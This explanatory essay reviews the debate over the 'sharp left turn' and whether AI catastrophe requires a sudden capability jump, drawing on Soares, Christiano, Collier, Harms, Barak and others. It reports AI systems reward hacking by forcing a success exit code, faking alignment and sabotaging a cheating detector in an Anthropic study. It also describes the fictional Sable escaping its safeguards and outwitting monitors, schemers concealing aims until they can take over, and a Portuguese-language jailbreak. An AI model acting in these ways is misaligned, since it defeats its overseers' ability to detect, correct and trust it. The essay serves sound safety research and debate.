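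It is less clear that Ev should be upset. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have argued that humans still have children, have not gone extinct, and may yet spread through the universe. Byrnes replies that the answer depends on what Ev wanted, which nobody can settle because she is fictional. A commenter on Soares's later post made the related point that people still tell stories, make friends and eat food, as they did in ancient Africa, so their *behaviour* generalized rather well even though reproduction never became their goal. AI developers choose the training situations as well as the target, and might be content with behaviour that generalizes this way. The human case shows that a designer can get something she did not plan, but not that the result will be a disaster for her.

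Byrnes thinks the surprises come from a loop in which people generate ideas, keep the ones that make sense, and build on those. Each round gives them new options that nothing earlier prepared them for. The loop took people from stone tools to nuclear weapons while their brains stayed much the same. He thinks Pope explains how ideas spread but not how people tell good ideas from bad ones. An AI that could run the whole loop would keep changing its own circumstances, even if it never redesigned itself. Byrnes thought in early 2025 that no publicly available model did this to any significant degree. The tests of invention described above suggest that models were still weak at judging ideas in late 2026.

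### The opposite claim

Pope and Beren Millidge, another researcher, think that alignment will generalize *further* than capabilities. People usually find it easier to know what they want than to bring it about. Byrnes says he has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is against making one. An AI that learns from human feedback should likewise know that people object to plagues long before it can make one, and it can ask when it is unsure.

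Soares accepts part of this. He told Christiano in 2022 that AI would be able to form a pretty good concept of what people want without much trouble. But he doubts the AI would act on it. People now understand what natural selection favoured in them, but this has not made them want it.

For the optimists to be right, the AI must care about human wishes as well as know them, and must keep caring as its ideas change. Byrnes thinks the two camps picture different amounts of supervision. If people are involved in nearly every step, as they mostly are with today's models, they can give feedback on each new option as it comes up. If an AI runs through many rounds alone, its motives have to survive changes in its concepts that nobody has checked. He expects companies to build the second kind of system and leans pessimistic. Still, he calls the survival of obedience "neither fine-by-default nor doomed",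 and would want to know how a particular AI was trained before saying more.

This seems to be the point of disagreement, and it means that whether a sharp left turn happens is partly a matter of choice. A company can decide how long an AI works before a person checks the results. But frequent checks will slow the work, and people can check only what they understand.

### Which research would survive the turn

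Soares calls alignment a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, not an extraordinarily difficult one, and says his pessimism comes from how few people are working on the part that matters. In July 2022, he reviewed the field's main approaches in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, asking whether each gave any reason to expect good behaviour to last through the sharp left turn. By his count, three approaches supported by MIRI addressed part of the problem, and one or two others might. Two more could make AI slightly safer if somebody else solved the problem. At least nine assumed the problem away or tried to get round it.

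One of the nine was work on making AI truthful, which Soares discussed through an imaginary version of the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. He wrote that a truthful AI would be useful, but that nobody had explained why truthfulness should survive the turn when other trained traits would not. He thought it would be easier to build an AI that reliably converted as much of the universe as possible into diamond, since diamond is a much simpler concept than truth, and nobody knew how to build that AI either.

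Cotton-Barratt answered that the work was never meant to solve the hard part, but that it might put society in a better position to deal with alignment later and draw in talented people who would not otherwise think about it. He disagreed that he had missed the point. He said he could not see the hard part clearly, and feared that tackling it directly too early would produce work he would later find irrelevant. He preferred to build up knowledge around it and revisit it from time to time.

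Christiano's reply was less favorable to the exercise. His group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), was working on "eliciting latent knowledge", or training a reporter that tells people what an AI knows. Soares predicted that the reporter would fail just as the AI's abilities began to grow rapidly, because the AI would form concepts that the reporter could not follow. If the reporter could follow them, it would also be a highly capable system, and people would need a way to ensure that it reported truthfully.

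Christiano found this too vague to use. ARC was already listing specific ways an AI might gain abilities outside ordinary training, such as searching for plans internally or working out better ways to think, and asking whether ARC's methods would keep up. He saw real problems there, but none that looked fatal. He added that an AI that was aligned so far would try to stay aligned as it found new ways of thinking. He also noted that existing methods fail for more basic reasons, so the idea of a sharp left turn had not come from a pattern in those failures.

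John Wentworth, whose research was among the few things Soares praised, agreed with Soares about method. He argued that stating the problem precisely is sometimes the hard part, and that a researcher who works only on failures that are easy to state will never get to it. Christiano replied that he was asking for examples, which are easier to give than a formal statement. Christiano's argument is stronger. A warning that a method will fail for reasons nobody can describe gives its developers nothing to fix, and it applies equally to every method, including the ones Soares likes.

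Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, whom Soares had combined into one imaginary sceptic, both said they were worried too. Shah agreed that his plans hardly addressed a sharp left turn, because he thought one unlikely and was preparing for the futures he expected. Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20 per cent. Soares's verdicts on at least these two therefore reflect a disagreement about what will happen, though he had presented it as a failure to face the problem.

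If the chance of a sharp left turn is anywhere near Ngo's figure, it would be strange for almost nobody to study it. Soares wanted more people to work on the problem. He said a hundred largely unrelated attempts would start to make him think the odds were good, even if he doubted each one. He also endorsed much more work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, though he thought its goals were too modest.

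### What would count against it

In a footnote to the companion post, Soares responds to Christiano's complaint that no evidence seemed able to contradict his view before the end. He says that good answers from AI to moral questions are "not much evidence either way", because he never expected AI to find such questions hard, and he lists them in advance so that nobody can later call this an excuse. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he cannot say which levels and only hopes to recognise them. Full superintelligence without a turn would also convince him, but by then it would hardly matter. He concedes that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, and says he does not find this convenient.

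Suppose that Soares's view implied an 80 per cent chance of the good behaviour seen in today's models, and the optimists' view implied a 95 per cent chance. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should then give Soares's view a probability of 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.95), or about 46 per cent. Soares could fairly call that a small change. But if his view had implied only a 40 per cent chance of the good behaviour, the answer would be about 30 per cent. Christiano objects that Soares never wrote down a figure, so nobody can tell how much less likely the good behaviour makes his view.

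If today's models are too weak for their good behaviour to count as evidence about the turn, their bad behaviour is not strong evidence either.

### Experiments on how alignment generalizes

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in November 2025 that comes fairly close to the question. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks where the cheats worked. One trick was to make the program exit early with the code that signals success. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to do things nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

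They then gave it ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in chats but kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. Its good conduct didn't extend to agent work as its skills did, which looks like a small version of what Soares describes.

The remedies that worked are evidence against Soares's view. More varied safety training helped, and so did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With that instruction, the model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its misaligned behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Apparently it had been learning that it was the sort of AI that breaks rules, and changing the instruction mostly stopped this. Developers can evidently influence how behaviour generalizes, sometimes with little effort. But they could see and measure this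 model's misbehaviour, which they could not do with a far more capable system that hid its aims.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* has a more discouraging result. Midtraining comes between a model's initial training on huge amounts of text and the later training that makes it a useful assistant. At this stage, OpenAI trained one version of a model on documents about aligned AI and another on documents about misaligned AI. The two versions scored differently on tests that resembled the documents, but the gap narrowed as the tests became less like the documents, and on realistic chat and agent tests the scores were not substantially different. OpenAI describes these as early results for one model and still hopes other versions of the method will do better.

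The result would not surprise Soares, but it supports his view only weakly. The bad documents had as little lasting effect as the good ones, so the method seems to have had only a shallow effect in either direction. The lesson for more capable systems is mainly about testing, since a method can look effective on questions close to its training and do almost nothing elsewhere.

Neither experiment made a model much more capable after its alignment training and then checked whether the alignment lasted. A closer test of the sharp left turn would be to make a well-behaved model far better at some field, without further alignment training, and see how it responds to correction. If it still behaved well, Soares could say that the gain in ability had been too small to matter, unless he had said beforehand how large a gain would be enough.

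## Whether the case for danger still needs a sudden jump

Soares conceded in 2022 that AI might become dangerous before it can improve itself. Some critics reply that his case still needs something sudden to happen. The dispute is hard to follow because people run three claims together:

- Recursive self-improvement concerns the cause of progress: AI improves AI, and gets better at improving it.
- Fast takeoff concerns time: AI goes from roughly human level to far above it in months, say, instead of decades.
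- Discontinuity concerns the size of a single step: one AI is so much more capable than its predecessors that experience with them is a poor guide to it.

Recursive self-improvement, a fast takeoff, and a sharp jump from one model to the next can each happen without the other two. If every round of self-improvement had to wait for a new chip factory, AI could improve itself for decades without anything sudden happening. A company that could buy ten times more computing power every few months might get a fast takeoff from human researchers alone. A new design might make one model very different from the last, and progress might then return to its usual pace.

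The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that self-improvement can produce faster-than-exponential growth without reaching infinity on a particular date. Growth reaches infinity only if the time an AI needs for each round of self-improvement falls towards zero quickly enough. Rounds that each take 80 per cent as long as the last, as in the earlier example, meet that condition. But if the rounds take a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, ten rounds take 2.9 years, a hundred take 5.2 and a thousand take 7.5, and there is no date by which all the rounds are finished.

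### Collier and Harms

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Clara Collier reviewed it for the magazine Asterisk that month. In her review, *More Was Possible*, she complained that the book's conclusion depends on fast takeoff, but that the book gives it two sentences in the introduction and doesn't defend it.

She was thinking of the authors' claim that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". People rarely solve a hard technical problem when they can't learn from their mistakes. But in her view, humanity would have only one shot if today's AI were so unlike superintelligence that studying it taught us nothing. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she thinks humanity gets several. She pointed out that AI has so far improved along fairly predictable lines. Yudkowsky had once expected it to spend almost no time between the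 level of a village idiot and Einstein's, but it has spent years there.

Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He asked which points in another reviewer's eight-point summary of the book need an intelligence explosion. The first four are that superintelligence is possible and will come eventually, that AI minds are alien and nobody knows how to give them chosen values, that training for ability produces goals the makers did not intend, and that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. Harms found that none of these depends on speed, though he conceded that slow progress might give people time to learn how to align AI. The last three, on near-certain extinction and the need to halt AI development or at least prepare to do so, build on the others.

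That leaves the fifth point, that people get only one chance. Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Past space missions are relevant experience, but a failed deflection still kills everyone. The comparison depends on time being short, since with fifty years' warning people could send a second mission if the first missed. His other reason, that a failure would be global, lethal and irreversible, is better because it would be true however slowly the AI had arrived.

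He also thought Collier was treating "continuous" as if it meant "slow". *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario, extends existing trends and arrives at an intelligence explosion that kills everyone. A fast takeoff also doesn't have to produce a single dominant AI, since several could take off side by side.

Collier had chosen the most extreme wording, about an intelligence explosion, but agreed in the comments that it was "not accurate". (The review now has "fast takeoff" where Harms quoted "intelligence explosion".) She still maintained that the book needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. Without one, she found the case "maybe plausible" but could not see how it could be certain. She would have accepted a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high, but this book's title makes a stronger claim.

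Harms then agreed that the book does not show disaster is certain. Another participant thought the authors meant only that the outcome was obvious unless people learned something surprising, which is a lower standard than proof.

The two of them ended up closer than their first posts suggest. Some made-up numbers illustrate their remaining disagreement. Suppose someone thinks a sudden jump has a 30 per cent chance of happening, and that AI would kill everyone in 95 per cent of futures with a jump and 40 per cent of futures without one. The overall risk is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.4, or about 57 per cent. Nobody should accept a risk that high, so the case for danger doesn't need the jump. But to reach 95 per cent overall without counting on a jump, someone has to believe that gradual progress is about as deadly as sudden progress. Yudkowsky and Soares do believe this, and Collier's complaint is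 that they never argued for it properly.

### What is new about Sable

The middle chapters of the book tell a story about an AI called Sable. Harms says that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show that their argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, so they deliberately wrote about an AI that can't improve itself much and doesn't become vastly superintelligent until it has already disempowered humanity.

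In the story, a company called Galvanic finishes training a model called Sable. Unlike earlier models, Sable has a long-term memory, does better on a problem the more machines it runs on at once, and reasons mostly in long lists of numbers instead of English. Galvanic leaves it to work on hard mathematics for sixteen hours overnight. In that time it realises that it can alter itself to gain new skills, and it finds a way round its training against escaping.

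Collier called this an AI that wakes up overnight with abilities and desires no earlier model had, and quoted the book's line, "A new sort of mind begins to think." Two defenders in the comments disagreed. One said that Sable does what AI had always done, which is to try things until it solves the problem, and that real models were already rewriting tests in order to pass them. The other went through her description sentence by sentence. He noted that the book asks whether Sable's thoughts are unprecedented and answers "Not really", since researchers had seen models thinking about how to avoid retraining as early as 2024. He added that Galvanic's engineers, not Sable, had arranged for it to reason in numbers. Sable also depends on three technical advances arriving together, but he thought one could describe the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in much the same way, with its tools, its training in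 step-by-step reasoning and its use of AI-written data.

Collier accepted the correction about the engineers. But she noted that Sable later develops ways of thinking that its makers can't read, and that it makes itself smarter during training, which no earlier model in the story could do. A commenter who otherwise sided with the authors agreed that a corrected version of her point still held, because the story contains a sudden gain in ability that breaks the company's monitoring.

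Yudkowsky and Soares compare the failure to that of an alarm that reacts to thoughts about gods throwing lightning. The alarm may work in both English and Spanish, but it will miss somebody who has begun to think about electricity and air pressure. They also note that companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users found that asking in Portuguese helped to get around the refusals.

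The Portuguese case is evidence that safeguards can fail when circumstances change, but it supports Collier as much as it does the authors. People found the gap, nobody died, and developers could learn from it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, made a related objection to the Sable story in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) and the discussion below it. He agreed that behaviour can get worse as models grow, but thought developers would see this happening. As he read the story, the sixteen-hour run added only a little training to a finished model. He did not believe that an alignment method could work and then fail completely after so little extra training.

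So Sable is a fair example of danger without an intelligence explosion, but a poor one of danger without a discontinuity, because Galvanic's experience with earlier models stops being a guide to Sable in a single night. The story could have been more gradual. One commenter imagined an earnest model that slowly picks up sarcasm while its humourless overseer goes on reading every sentence literally. That example needs no jump in ability, though it also leaves months in which somebody else might notice the change.

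### One chance or many

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI, made the fullest case for gradual progress in the comments under Harms's post. He argued that in an intelligence explosion, an experimental project could become able to take over the world before anyone could repair it, so its makers would have to get its alignment right beforehand. Without an explosion, companies would release imperfect systems, see what goes wrong and fix it in the next version. Power would pass to AI gradually, and no single release would have to be perfect.

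A commenter answered that the authors' claim concerns the first "sufficiently critical try", meaning the first AI powerful enough that people lose control of the world if its alignment has failed. Even if AI reaches that level gradually, people must still align that AI correctly on the first try.

Barnett responded that there may never be such a test. He compared AI to genetically engineered humans. If the technology kept improving, engineered people would eventually be better than everyone else at everything. They might become strong enough to seize power together, but he thought it more likely that they would hold more and more of the good jobs, public offices and wealth. Nobody could point to the moment when "the superhuman" arrived.

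In a comment on Barak's post, Yudkowsky argued in general terms that people can observe their failures and learn from them only before a certain point, after which "failure kills the observer". In his view, alignment still has to carry over from one side to the other even if the transition is smooth. In the book, the gap is between an AI that could not kill everyone and one that would succeed if it tried. MIRI's online resources illustrate it with a co-worker called Bob, who is being considered for dictator of a country. He might first be tried out as mock dictator of a town. But Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

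This kind of break differs from the one in the Sable story. Bob's options have changed, though he may be no cleverer than before, and a small increase in ability could change an AI's options just as much. Yudkowsky and Soares's case therefore doesn't need a sudden jump in ability, as long as an AI behaves differently once it can win.

It is much less clear whether an AI would fail in a new situation. One commenter observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so new situations don't always break things. Barak thought the story of Bob left out most of Bob's career. In his view, AI would do the work of an intern, then of a junior employee, then of a manager, and perhaps eventually run a town and a province. A disloyal AI would have to hide its aims perfectly at every stage, while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak expected increasingly large failures along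 the way. He admitted that people might explain them away, in which case humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

Another commenter put the worry more precisely. Let X be the level of ability above which a scheming AI can reliably hide its intentions, and Y the level at which AI can take over. If AI reaches Y first, some AI will try something and get caught before AI reaches X, and Barak's method will have failures to work with. If AI reaches X first, developers can study only the schemers that aren't capable enough to hide, and must hope that what they learn applies to all the more capable ones up to Y.

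A slow takeoff helps a lot in the first case. It helps less in the second than Barnett suggests, because the extra years produce no more visible failures. People might still use those years to learn to read an AI's internal workings or to build defences. Barak noted that people with AI assistants also become harder to overpower as AI improves, and Collier noted that taking over depends on the opposition as well as on the AI. She doubted, for instance, that an AI could design a working bioweapon without many slow laboratory experiments. Y therefore changes over time, at a rate that depends partly on what people do.

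Much of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one, which Paul Christiano has said Yudkowsky often does. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments, as does Harms, who believes that Yudkowsky regards current work as insufficient, not irrelevant. That view is easier to defend, but "insufficient" is a matter of degree, and it depends on how much people will have learned by the first critical try.

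Barnett's picture is not obviously safe either. As another participant pointed out, people could lose control gradually and pass the point of no return long before anything looks like a takeover. If every company hands AI a little more control each year because its rivals do, there may be no single critical try and no moment when anyone decides to stop.

### Has MIRI's position changed since 2022?

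*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, which MIRI's staff and the two authors have since published in the book's online resources, answers its title question with "Probably." They think it "decently likely" that an AI will learn to improve itself and become superintelligent with unprecedented speed. But they say their argument doesn't require this, only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. In their view, a possible fast takeoff is a reason to act soon but makes no difference to the outcome.

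This is almost exactly what Soares said about self-improvement in 2022. The position on thresholds has changed more. In 2022 he expected the danger to begin at whichever threshold AI crossed first, and the sharp left turn was central to his pessimism. The resources still defend the idea of thresholds, but now say they matter little to whether everyone dies.

The defence again relies on nuclear chain reactions and on the gap between chimpanzees and humans. MIRI says that human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and otherwise very similar, while AI models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from the 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) of GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. But a thousandfold increase amounts to growing three- or fourfold five or six times in a row, and none of those steps produced an AI that far surpassed people.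 MIRI concedes that nobody knows where the thresholds are, and the comparison with brains gives some reason to expect one but hardly helps to locate it.

In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's staff still say that human-level AI is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence. In the discussion below that statement, one participant asked whether three years of working with near-human AI would change the conclusion. Collier and Barak would presumably say it might, since three years is long enough to see several generations of models fail.

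Companies, meanwhile, have begun to plan for self-improvement. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that most of the biggest AI companies are on record as trying to build superintelligence, and some now openly aim to have AI do the research. If that works, it could weaken the case for gradual progress, though MIRI's own argument doesn't need it to work. Barnett and Barak rely on people having time between generations of models to notice and repair failures. Automated research could shorten that time, and a company in a race might not choose to wait.

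Dropping premises has made MIRI's argument harder to refute, but also to test. In 2022 Soares said he could change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. If the decisive change comes only when an AI could win, smooth progress up to that point is much weaker evidence against the argument. Two months after his exchange under Harms's post, Barnett pressed this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which criticizes the book directly.

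Barak had asked whether any evidence from current AI would change Yudkowsky's expectations. A commenter who shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism answered for himself. He wrote that either of two developments would make the world look much saner to him, though it probably wouldn't change his overall view. The first is that models almost never fail safety tests within their abilities, which would include never deleting a user's whole codebase and never lying in their written reasoning. The second is that humans completely understand GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019.
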